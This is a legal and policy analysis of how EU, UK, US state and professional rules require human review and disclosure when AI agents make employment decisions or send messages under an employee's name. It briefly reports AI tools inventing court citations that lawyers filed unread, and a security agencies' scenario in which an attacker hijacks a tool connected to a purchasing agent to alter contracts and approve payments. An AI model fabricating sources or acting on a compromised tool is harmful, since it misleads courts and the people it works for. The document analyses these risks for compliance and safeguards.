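The draft guidance accepts that software makes no automated decision when it only applies a simple rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a shop takes. An employer might argue the same about an agent that judges whether someone's absences justify dismissal, but the argument would probably fail because the agent is evaluating that person. The argument is more plausible for a rule like "send a reminder after three late arrivals", but a reminder is unlikely to be a significant decision anyway.

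The guidance was still a draft in late November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO expected to publish a final version in the summer. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed the guidance as forthcoming on 13 November, as did the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* on 24 November. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account, but Mondaq does not expect it to take effect before 2027.

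Employers can still plan around the draft. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy describes the requirement for active rather than token human involvement as the ICO's long-standing view, so the final version will probably keep it. In its draft impact assessment for the guidance, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### What the UK regulator expects of AI agents

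An AI agent complicates the test because it takes many steps and a human may see only one. On 8 October 2026 the ICO asked organisations for evidence on how they manage AI agents and set out its current expectations. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that employers must assess whether the rules on automated decisions apply across the agent's whole workflow. A single human intervention in a series of agent decisions may not be enough.

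In the earlier example of 60 job applications, the manager may review the agent's top six carefully, but no human reviews its rejection of the other 54. Employers can have someone read the applications the agent ranked low, or treat those rejections as solely automated and apply the safeguards.

The manager's view of the six also depends on what the agent did before. If its summary of an application leaves out a relevant qualification, she may reject the applicant without knowing about it. Giving her the original documents helps, but only if she has time to read them.

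Several of the ICO's other expectations affect employment decisions:

- Each agent should have a registered owner, a set purpose and defined permissions. The owner need not be the employee whose name the agent uses.
- The employer should be able to reconstruct what the agent did, and humans should take part at critical moments.
- An instruction to an agent does not give the employer a lawful basis for everything the agent then does with personal data.
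- An agent may not reuse personal data merely because it has found a new use for it. If it read about an employee's hospital appointment while moving a meeting, it should not use that information later to assess her attendance.

These expectations are provisional. The call for evidence closed on 20 November, and Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, expects the ICO to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027. But the ICO has been consistent on the central point that some human involvement does not necessarily take a decision outside the rules. It repeated this in November, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*.

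### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates both AI systems and how organisations use them. It classes many employment systems as *high-risk*, including those intended to filter applications, decide on promotion or termination, allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or monitor performance.

Article 14 mainly concerns the *provider*, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people should be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

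Article 26 applies to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, which here is the employer. It must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The support requirement helps the sales manager, because an employer that gives her no time to review would find it hard to argue that it supported her. The employer must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system, and tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Under Article 86, a person significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

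These duties do not yet apply to employment systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

Human involvement does not by itself take an employer's system out of the high-risk class, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification. This fits the Act's structure. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight can hardly exempt them.

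The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment. But it never exempts a system that profiles people, and profiling includes evaluating someone's reliability or performance at work. An AI agent that reviews attendance and recommends dismissals almost certainly profiles people, while a tool that only converts application forms to a common format probably doesn't.

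An employer can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 if it puts a general-purpose agent to a high-risk use. For example, a mailbox assistant is not high-risk if its provider intended it for correspondence, but it can become so if an employer uses it to assess staff for dismissal. The employer then also takes on the provider's design and documentation duties, which few employers could meet.

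### California's privacy regulations

The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decisions took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules described here. The regulations cover businesses subject to the California Consumer Privacy Act, including most with annual revenue above about $26.6 million. The Act also gives rights to employees and job applicants.

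The rules apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in a significant decision. Hiring, promotion, demotion, suspension and termination all qualify. Technology substantially replaces a human if the business uses its output to make the decision without human involvement, which the regulations define in three parts. The human must:

1. know how to interpret and use the output;
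2. review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The human reviewer must meet all three conditions. A junior recruiter who studies every file but can't overrule the ranking lacks the required authority, and a director who has full authority but reads only the score hasn't done the required review. An employer that meets the test is exempt from these particular rules, so it has a reason to make the review real and to be able to prove it.

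An employer that fails the test may still automate the decision, but before using the technology it must give notice explaining the purpose, how the technology works and what rights people have. People can ask how the employer used the technology in their case. They can also opt out, with some exceptions. The exception that covers dismissals requires the employer to offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

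### The No Robo Bosses Act

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, after vetoing a broader bill in 2025. Section 1526.7 of the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), sets the start date at 1 July 2027, and the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) gives the same date.

The Act's rules on human review and notice cover only discipline and termination, so they don't apply when an employer rejects a job applicant. Its general bans aren't limited to those decisions. An employer may not use an automated decision system to break employment or civil rights law, to infer protected characteristics such as an employee's religion or disability, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and penalise them for it. The Act defines an automated decision system broadly enough to include an AI agent that recommends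 dismissing someone. The definition probably doesn't cover an agent that only drafts the letter after a manager has decided, because the agent hasn't assisted her decision.

An employer may not rely "solely" on such a system for a disciplinary or termination decision. An employer that relies "primarily" on the output must have a human corroborate the decision by checking the output against the underlying data or other evidence before acting on it. The reviewer can use manager evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

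This duty is weaker than the one legislators first considered. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a June 2026 version required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation. The enacted text allows the reviewer to use either the data behind the output or other relevant information. Read literally, it would let a manager corroborate an attendance recommendation by checking the attendance log that the agent had used. She would notice if the agent had miscounted the days, but not if the log failed to separate protected leave from other absences. A careful employer will therefore check a second source, even though the text may not require it.

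The Act does not define "primarily", and the National Law Review expects litigation over this. An employer has an obvious incentive to claim that the output was only one factor, because it would then owe neither corroboration nor notice. The Act counters this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This provision refers to "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions, but the duties refer to disciplinary and termination decisions. The National Law Review interprets it as covering termination, which is probably what legislators meant, but an employer that dismissed someone could argue otherwise. The word "deactivation" looks like a remnant of earlier versions that also covered deactivating workers' accounts.

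An employer that relied primarily on the system must give the employee a separate written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must explain that:

- the employer relied primarily on an automated system;
- a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output;
- the employee can contact a named human for more information and can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used;
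- the employer may not retaliate against her for using these rights.

The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the Act, which carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees. Legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages directly, but according to the National Law Review, employees may try to bring claims under another California statute that lets them pursue labour code penalties. Unionised employers can agree with the union to waive the Act if their collective agreement meets certain conditions, including protection from algorithmic management.

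SB 947 does not replace the privacy regulations. A covered business may have to give one notice under those regulations before it uses the system and another under SB 947 after the decision.

### Colorado's SB 26-189

Colorado passed a broad AI statute in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, starts on 1 January 2027 and gives people rights when automated technology materially influences a consequential decision, including one about employment.

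This law can apply even when a manager makes the final decision, because a recommendation can materially influence her. Employers therefore can't avoid the law by adding an approval step, as they might hope to do under Article 22 or California's privacy regulations.

The employer must tell people that it uses such technology. If the outcome is adverse, the employer has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in it. The person can then correct wrong personal data and ask for meaningful human review, which the employer must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. The law thus relies mainly on review after the decision, when the employee has already lost her job, though she can supply facts that the first reviewer never saw.

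### The tests compared

| Law and status in December 2026 | Trigger | Reviewer's duty | Notice to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with SCHUFA (in force) | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which another company draws strongly | Consider the relevant data, with the authority and competence to change the result | That the decision is automated, the logic involved and the likely consequences |
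| UK Articles 22A to 22D (in force; ICO guidance in draft) | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Review each case before the decision applies, with training and authority | Information about the decision and how to comment, get human intervention and contest it |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from 2 December 2027 for employment) | A high-risk employment system, with or without a human reviewer | Oversee the system with competence, training, authority and support | Before use at work, and when the system helps to decide about someone; an explanation on request |
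| California privacy regulations (compliance by 1 January 2027) | A significant decision without human involvement that meets the three-part test | Understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and be able to change the decision | Before use, with rights to information and to opt out or appeal |
| California SB 947 (from 1 July 2027) | Discipline or termination based solely or primarily on a system's output | Corroborate the output, or the employer must not use it | A separate written notice with the decision |
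| Colorado SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | Technology that materially influences a consequential decision | Reconsider an adverse decision when the person asks | That the employer uses the technology, and an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome |

### One click on "approve"

Suppose the sales manager's AI agent also monitors attendance. It finds that one of her sales representatives missed 14 working days in three months and recommends dismissal. On 12 of those days the representative was on approved leave for an illness related to her pregnancy. The agent had access to the attendance log, which shows only "absent", but not to the leave records.

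The manager sees the recommendation, the number 14 and a finished letter. She clicks "approve" without opening anything else, and the letter goes out under her name. The results below assume this happens in each jurisdiction once its law applies.

| Law | Result of the click | What would pass |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Fails. The decision is solely automated in substance, and no exception fits. | A reviewer with authority checks the absences against the leave records and decides before any letter goes out. |
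| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Fails the test of meaningful involvement. If the decision also uses health data, Article 22B rules it out unless a narrow condition applies. | The same check by a trained reviewer, with a record of what she did. |
| EU AI Act | The click alone does not settle it. The employer fails if the manager lacked training, authority or support. | A trained reviewer with enough time, the leave records and a working way to reject the output, plus the required notices. |
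| California privacy regulations | Fails the second part, because she analysed nothing. The employer then owes the notices and an opt-out or appeal. | She understands the output, analyses it together with the leave records and can reject it. |
| California SB 947 | Fails. Nobody corroborated the output. | A human compares the output with other evidence, finds it misleading and drops it. |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The click does not take the decision outside the law. | Notice, a timely explanation, a chance to correct the absence record and a real reconsideration. |

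Under SB 947, it makes little difference whether a court treats the click as sole or primary reliance on the output, because the law forbids sole reliance and requires corroboration for primary reliance, and no one corroborated the output. The employer can't fix this in the written notice, because the notice would have to claim falsely that a human had done so.

The UK result depends on whether the data counts as health data. A log that shows only "absent" may not, even though the absences were due to illness. In that case Article 22B might not apply, and the employer could in principle make a solely automated decision with the Article 22C safeguards. The representative would then have to use those safeguards to point out the leave herself.

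Replying that she knows her own team and didn't need to open the file would make the employer's position worse. Either the manager knew about the leave and approved a dismissal for a reason she should have recognised as unlawful, or she approved it without knowing about the leave, which was the decisive fact. The same reply could be a good one in another case, since a manager who has spent weeks discussing absences with an employee may need only seconds to decide.

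This dismissal would be unlawful even with better review. EU and UK law protect employees from being dismissed for pregnancy-related absence. In the United States, employers may not count leave under the federal Family and Medical Leave Act against an employee in an attendance policy, and California has its own pregnancy leave. The dismissal would also breach SB 947's general ban on using an automated system to break employment law. An adequate reviewer would therefore have to reject this recommendation.

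That review need not take long. The reviewer compares the 14 dates with the leave records, finds that 12 were protected, and rejects the recommendation as misleading. But a line manager often has no access to leave records, for good privacy reasons. The employer can show her which days were approved leave without giving the medical cause, or it can make someone in HR the reviewer. If it does neither, the manager can approve the wrong letter even after reading everything on her screen.

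If all 14 absences had been unexplained, the same steps could have supported a dismissal. The reviewer would check the dates against the leave records, ask the representative for her account, read her file and consider a warning instead. If the reviewer still decided on dismissal, she would record her reasons before the letter was sent. In California, the employer would enclose the separate notice if it had relied primarily on the agent's output, and this time the statement about corroboration would be true.

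## Messages under an employee's name: disclosure and required review

Of the sales manager's 400 weekly messages, 392 have nothing to do with anyone's job or application, so the rules on decisions about people don't cover them. Her employer must still work out whether recipients have to be told that an AI system wrote to them. In the EU, that depends mostly on whether a human read and sent the message. In the United States, the disclosure rules are patchier, but brokers and lawyers must check certain messages and documents before they go out.

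### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, a company that provides an AI system intended to interact directly with people must design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the Digital Omnibus did not postpone this duty.

This duty falls on the provider. An employer that buys a mailbox agent depends on its vendor for the notice, but an employer that builds an agent for its own use is itself the provider. The sales manager has no separate duty under the article. If her employer deletes the vendor's notice, Article 50(1) does not clearly make the employer liable, but hiding the AI from consumers could breach EU rules on unfair commercial practices.

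The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) gives the fullest explanation of the article. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. According to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the text approved on 20 July was a draft that would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The Commission's download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted and lists 23 language versions.

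Under the guidelines, Article 50(1) covers AI agents that perform tasks such as managing correspondence and negotiating and concluding contracts. The agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. A signature block with only the sales manager's name shows the recipient whom the agent acts for, but not that it is artificial.

A vendor often can't predict whom its agent will write to. When it can't, it must design the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever the agent is reasonably likely to reach a human, including one acting for a company. A purchasing manager at a business customer therefore has the same right to know as a consumer. The rule doesn't cover messages between two agents if no human is meant to see them.

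No notice is necessary if it is obvious that a person is dealing with AI, but the European Commission limits this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. Its examples include an internal HR assistant used by trained staff who know that it is AI. An email from a manager's address can hardly qualify, even when it goes to a colleague in the same office, because the manager's name suggests a human sender.

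A provider that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. American and British vendors can also be liable if people in the EU use their system's output, but only for use they could have foreseen.

### A reviewed draft and an unread reply

If an employee uses an AI tool to help her write to customers, the customers are dealing with her and need no notice. Cases are harder when a human could have checked the message but may not have. The European Commission says the "mere possibility for humans to intervene" does not remove the duty to give notice. AI text in a conversation needs no notice only if it has been "properly reviewed and sent by humans" who are the main people in that conversation.

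That wording contains two conditions, and some forms of review meet only one of them.

| Arrangement | Is a notice necessary under Article 50(1)? |
|---|---|
| The manager edits an AI draft and sends it | No |
| She reads a message in the approval queue and accepts it | Probably not, because her approval sends it |
| She accepts 50 messages in two minutes | Probably, because she has not properly reviewed them |
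| The message goes out after 30 minutes unless she stops it | Yes, because the software sends it, even if she read it |
| She checks a tenth of the messages the next day | Yes |
| Her mailbox returns a fixed out-of-office text | No, because no AI is involved |

The guidelines don't specify how much reading "properly" requires in an email exchange. An employer that leaves out the notice because its staff review every message should therefore be able to show that they do.

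The notice must be visible where the recipient encounters the AI. The guidelines' example is a label at the top of an email. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough by itself, nor is a hidden marker that only software can detect. Vague references to an "assistant" are also insufficient under the guidelines, so "Sent by Dana's digital assistant" would fail, since many managers have human assistants. An employer that renames Read AI's Digital Twin could have the same problem.

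One notice before the first exchange is usually enough, although the European Commission expects reminders where people are more easily misled, for example in complaints handling, insurance or financial advice. Each new person needs their own notice. If a customer copies in her finance director on the fourth email, he hasn't seen the notice in the first. Including the notice in every message is simpler. The agent must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

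Article 50(2) also requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can read, and to make a means of detection available. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Spelling corrections and translations are exempt, but a rewrite that changes the style and meaning is not. Human review does not exempt a text either. The sales manager may therefore lawfully send an AI draft without telling the customer, but the customer may still be able to detect that AI wrote it. Detection won't always work, because editing can weaken the marks.

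### Text published for the public

Article 50(4) requires the deployer, here the employer, to label AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. Business correspondence and posts on an internal network don't count as published. The rule probably covers a blog post about product safety under the chief executive's name and a report for investors on a listed company's website. Ordinary advertisements are outside the rule unless they make claims about matters such as health or sustainability.

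The employer can leave out the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. In the European Commission's guidelines, human review means a deliberate examination of the substance, including at least a fact-check, by someone who knows the subject. A spell-check, a written policy that nobody applies or a quick approval does not qualify. The exemption no longer applies if someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the reviewer signs off.

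Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The company should publish the identity and contact details of whoever holds it somewhere easy to find.

The guidelines do not prescribe a particular record of the review. An employer can rely on professional standards or sign the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content, published in June 2026. An employer that hasn't signed the code must explain how its own measures satisfy the law and can expect more questions from regulators. In either case, a time stamp next to the word "approved" would prove little. Better evidence would identify the reviewer, the facts she checked and the exact version she approved, so that a regulator could see whether anyone ran the text through AI again afterwards.

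### Disclosure laws in the United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no federal law like Article 50, although the Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers. Several states have disclosure laws, and three of these differ in how they treat a message from an employee's account.

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and encourage a sale. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability. But the law defines a bot as an automated account on which a person takes almost none of the actions, and it covers public-facing websites and applications. It probably doesn't cover a mailbox that a sales manager also uses to write her own email.

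Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, as amended in 2025, requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI to a consumer who clearly asks whether they are dealing with a human. People in regulated occupations must disclose it without being asked in certain high-risk exchanges, such as when AI collects health data and gives personal advice. The Act defines generative AI as producing its output "with limited or no human oversight", so the Act does not seem to cover a draft that an employee has read and corrected.

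Maine's law, in force since September 2025, is the one most likely to affect an AI agent that answers customers by email. A business may not use AI chatbots or similar technology in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are dealing with a human, unless it clearly tells them they are not. The law seems clearly to cover an AI-written reply that carries a manager's signature but that the manager never read. If the manager has read and sent the message, the law probably does not apply, because the customer is dealing with a human.

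The Utah and Maine rules protect consumers, so they don't normally help a company that buys from another company. The United Kingdom has no equivalent of Article 50, though its consumer law forbids misleading customers about things that affect their decisions. An employer with customers in several places will probably find it easiest to label every message that nobody has read before it goes out, wherever the recipient is.

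### Brokers: which messages need approval first

US brokerage firms have long had to decide which messages a supervisor must read. Their rules come from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees them under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

FINRA's Rule 2210 classifies written messages by audience. A *retail communication* reaches more than 25 retail investors within any 30 days, and *correspondence* reaches 25 or fewer. A *principal*, meaning a supervisor who has passed the relevant examination, must approve most retail communications before the firm uses them. Exceptions include messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's services.

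Rule 3110 allows firms to review correspondence based on risk. Each firm decides, based on its business and customers, which messages a principal reads and whether that happens before or after they are sent. Its procedures must still identify certain matters, such as customer complaints and instructions about money or securities. A firm that doesn't review all correspondence before sending it must train its staff, document the training and monitor whether staff follow the procedures.

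Suppose a broker's AI agent answers ten clients who have asked about their own accounts. These replies are correspondence, so the firm may choose to review only some of them. If the agent then sends a note recommending a bond fund to 15 retail clients this week and another 15 next week, it will have reached 30 within 30 days, so a principal must approve the note before the first one goes out. A veto window would not satisfy the rule, because a principal who stays silent has not approved the note. It is less clear how the rule applies if the agent writes 30 personalized versions of the same recommendation. A cautious firm would treat them as one retail communication, since all the clients are being sold the same fund.

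Rule 3110 also requires the firm's record of a review to identify the reviewer, the message, the date and what the firm did about any significant problem. Merely opening a message is not sufficient review. FINRA wrote that rule before language models were in common use, but it applies equally to an employee who clicks through a queue of AI drafts.

FINRA's *GenAI* confirms that its rules on supervision, communications and record-keeping apply to AI as they would to any other tool, and FINRA has not created separate rules for AI. Its December 2025 oversight report includes a new section on generative AI (FINRA, 2025). Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) reports that FINRA published observations on AI agents on 27 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *FINRA highlights supervisory risks and use cases for agentic AI*, the main risks FINRA identified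 are that agents may act without meaningful human validation or beyond their user's authority, and that their many steps can be hard to reconstruct afterwards.

According to the law firm Shumaker, FINRA recommends that agents able to act or transact should have a narrow scope, limited permissions, a record of their actions and explicit human checkpoints before they act. Shumaker also advises firms to require approval before they use any AI-assisted content. That goes further than Rule 3110, which lets a firm send routine correspondence unread. The stricter policy makes sense for a new agent whose error rate is unknown, but it would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. FINRA may add detail, since it asks firms in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* to report how they use agents and plans to draw on their answers in future guidance.

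### Lawyers: answering for a signature

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing professional duties to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, because the states make the binding rules. How much checking it requires depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has AI summarise a large set of contracts does not have to read them all if she has tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. But she must check the output, including the citations, before she files anything in court.

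The opinion requires a lawyer to tell a client about her use of AI if the client asks or if the output will influence the client's significant decisions, but she doesn't have to disclose every use. She also needs the client's informed consent before she enters confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard paragraph in her engagement letter is not enough to obtain it.

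Courts have been strict with lawyers who sign what they haven't read. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research, and it invented several court decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing that cited them, because Schwartz was not admitted to the court hearing the case. LoDuca had not read the decisions either. A federal judge in New York ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000, in part because they had stood by the invented cases after the other side questioned them.

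In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a federal court in Wyoming considered a motion that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. One lawyer had drafted the motion with AI, and the judge fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. The judge also fined two colleagues $1,000 each for signing the motion without reading it, although neither had used the AI tool.

AI can also introduce errors when it edits a carefully written draft. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a lawyer told a California appeal court that he had written his brief himself, used ChatGPT to improve it and filed it without reading the result. Of the 23 quotations in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated. The court fined him $10,000. The Commission's rule on AI edits after sign-off addresses the same risk. An employer could apply it to email by having the reviewer approve only the final text.

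Fines haven't stopped the practice. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama thought fines were too weak a deterrent and disqualified three lawyers from the case. The same year, in *Ayinde v Haringey*, the English High Court warned that lawyers who put false material before a court could face contempt proceedings.

SB 574, a 2026 California measure, makes the duty to read more specific. Under the version the state Senate passed in January, the responsible lawyer must personally read and verify every citation in a brief before filing it. She must also take reasonable steps to check and correct other AI output, and may not enter confidential information into a public AI system. Arbitrators may not delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI. Later amendments may have changed these details.

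Under this version, a lawyer can have AI write the brief but must read the citations herself. Most employers don't need such a strict rule, but they could apply it to the few messages in which a single false statement does serious damage, such as a reference for a former employee or a message that states a contract term.

### How recipients judge AI-assisted messages

Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed about 1,100 professionals for *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing* (2025). They showed participants a congratulatory message and told them how much AI had helped to write it. When a supervisor had used only a little AI, 83% considered the supervisor sincere and 95% found the message professional. With heavy use, 40% to 52% considered the supervisor sincere and 69% to 73% found the message professional. Participants were more lenient about their own use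 of AI than about their supervisor's.

Recipients value the supervisor's own thought in a congratulatory message, as they do in an appraisal, so the result is weaker evidence about a reply with an old invoice attached.

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann tested a wider range of tasks in *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025). In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than those who did not. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that he had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%. Participants saw the use of AI as less legitimate, meaning less in line with how such work should be done. The effect was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology.

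Disclosing the use of AI reduced trust even when softer wording mentioned that a human had reviewed the work, and it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. But trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI, so an employee who hides it risks losing more trust than one who discloses it.

In two studies, AI improved how messages were received, but believing or suspecting that AI was involved had the opposite effect. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak had people describe a difficult situation and receive a reply. AI replies made them feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Jess Hohenstein and colleagues found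 that people who used AI-suggested replies in a chat came across as more cooperative, but people whose partners suspected them of using such replies came across as less cooperative.

People who suspect that AI wrote a message are often wrong. Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman found in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023) that 4,600 participants could not reliably tell AI-written self-descriptions from human ones. Recipients may therefore lose trust in an employee over a message she wrote herself. A customer is also unlikely to detect AI from the prose of one email. He is more likely to notice that a long reply arrived within seconds, or to use one of the detection tools that Article 50(2) requires.

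If discovery reduces trust twice as much as disclosure would, hiding the AI is worse on average once the chance of discovery exceeds one half. Even a small risk per email adds up over a long business relationship. If each email independently carries a 1% chance of discovery, a customer who receives 70 emails has about an even chance of finding out.

This calculation matters only where the law allows a choice, and it leaves out the recipient's interest in knowing. Many of the experiments used written scenarios about strangers, so they can't show how a customer of ten years would react, or whether the loss fades as people get used to AI. The case for disclosure is still strong for messages the manager hasn't read, because her signature suggests that she considered the content. When she has read, corrected and adopted a draft, her signature is accurate and silence is easier to defend, though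 she should still answer honestly if someone asks.

### Sample wording

The examples below are for an invented sales manager, Dana Reed of Northfield Tools. The employer should use them only where every statement in them is true.

*A reviewed draft* needs no notice under Article 50(1). If a customer has asked about AI, or a contract requires disclosure, Dana can add a sentence above her signature:

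> I used an AI tool to draft this email. I have read it and checked the price and delivery date myself.

A disclosure that names what Dana checked is better than "reviewed by a human", which could describe a glance. For condolences or an employee's appraisal, no disclosure wording is likely to help much, and Dana should write the message herself.

*An unreviewed reply* needs its notice at the top, before the greeting:

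> An AI system wrote and sent this email on behalf of Dana Reed, sales manager at Northfield Tools. Nobody read it before it went out. The system can help with orders and invoices, but it cannot agree prices, delivery dates or contract terms. If you would like a person to answer, reply with the word "person".

This notice discloses both the AI and the person it acts for. The sentence about prices makes it harder for a customer to argue that he reasonably relied on a discount, but the employer should also block such offers in the software. Under a veto window, "Nobody read it" may be false, so "Dana may not have read it before it went out" is more accurate. The employer must make sure a request for a person reaches someone, even when Dana is busy.

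*An absence reply* also has to explain when a human will be available:

> Dana Reed is away until 14 March. An AI system wrote this reply and is answering her routine email until then. Dana will not see your message before she returns. For a price, a delivery date or anything urgent, please contact her colleague Sam Ortiz.

The reply shouldn't mention why Dana is away, particularly if she is ill. Sam needs to know that customers will contact him, and he needs access to the earlier messages, including those the AI system sent. If the system has nothing useful to add, a fixed out-of-office message is enough and needs no AI notice.

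## Choosing the level of review for each kind of action

For most of the sales manager's 400 weekly messages, no law specifies who has to read them, so her employer has to decide. A single setting for the whole mailbox won't work well, because she either spends much of her review time on meeting confirmations or leaves the agent able to give discounts without her approval.

The employer can list the actions the system can take, apply the minimum review the law requires to each, and then make the review stricter where the risk is higher.

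### Listing what the system can do

The list should cover everything the software's permissions allow, which is usually more than the employer has in mind. An agent installed to answer questions about invoices may also be able to delete calendar entries, forward attachments and write to strangers. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives two typical examples: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, and an email assistant with write access to any inbox. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the paper jointly with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency and their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

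In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company lets an agent handle purchasing approvals and email with vendors. It gives the agent broad access to financial systems, mailboxes and contracts, and checks those permissions only on the first day. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out these actions. An employer that never listed changing contracts among its agent's possible actions would have set no review for it.

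Each entry should name one action and one kind of recipient, such as "quotes a list price to an existing customer" rather than "sends email", which is too broad to be useful. A message that does two things gets the stricter of the two reviews.

Some entries can then come off the list. The agencies suggest simplifying or dropping low-value processes before giving them to an agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, adds that ordinary software with fixed rules does some jobs better than an agent. If many of the manager's routine replies explain how to download an old invoice, a clear link on the website could replace both the agent and the reviewer.

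### Six levels of review

The scale below runs from the most human involvement to the least, so a stricter review has a lower number.

| Level | What the human sees | What she can still change | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suggestion only | Advice, such as points to raise or customers to call | Everything, because she decides and writes herself | Appraisals, condolences, decisions about people |
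| 2. Draft that the employee edits and sends | The full text in her own mail program | Wording, recipients, attachments and whether to write at all | Messages that need her judgment but take time to write |
| 3. Approval before sending | The finished message or action, waiting for her | She can accept it, reject it or ask for a new version | Prices, delivery dates, contract terms |
| 4. Veto window | The finished message and a deadline, if she looks in time | She can stop it until the delay ends | Urgent, low-stakes messages while she is at her desk |
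| 5. Sending within fixed limits, with sampled review | Some of the messages, after they have gone out | The limits and future messages; she can also send corrections | Frequent routine replies with cheap, fixable errors |
| 6. Sending with monitoring only | Message counts, alerts and complaints | She can tighten the limits or switch the system off | Actions whose errors cost little and soon come to light |

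The biggest step on this scale is between levels 3 and 4, because from level 4 on, messages can go out without anyone's approval.

When an AI system leaves a draft in an employee's mail program, she can change a sentence as easily as she can send it. If the same text reaches her in an approval queue, accepting it is easier and faster than asking for a new version.

The law rules out some levels of review for some actions. For example, a veto window is not enough for a decision that legally requires meaningful human involvement. The employer should mark these legal minimums on its list before it considers cost, because saving money does not justify going below them.

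### What calls for stricter review

The easiest criterion to apply is whether anyone can undo the act. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation. Some external emails are harder to repair than others. A second message can correct a wrong link, but it can't undo telling a customer the lowest price the company would accept. Timing matters too, since a mistake about a meeting next week is less likely to do harm than one about a meeting in ten minutes.

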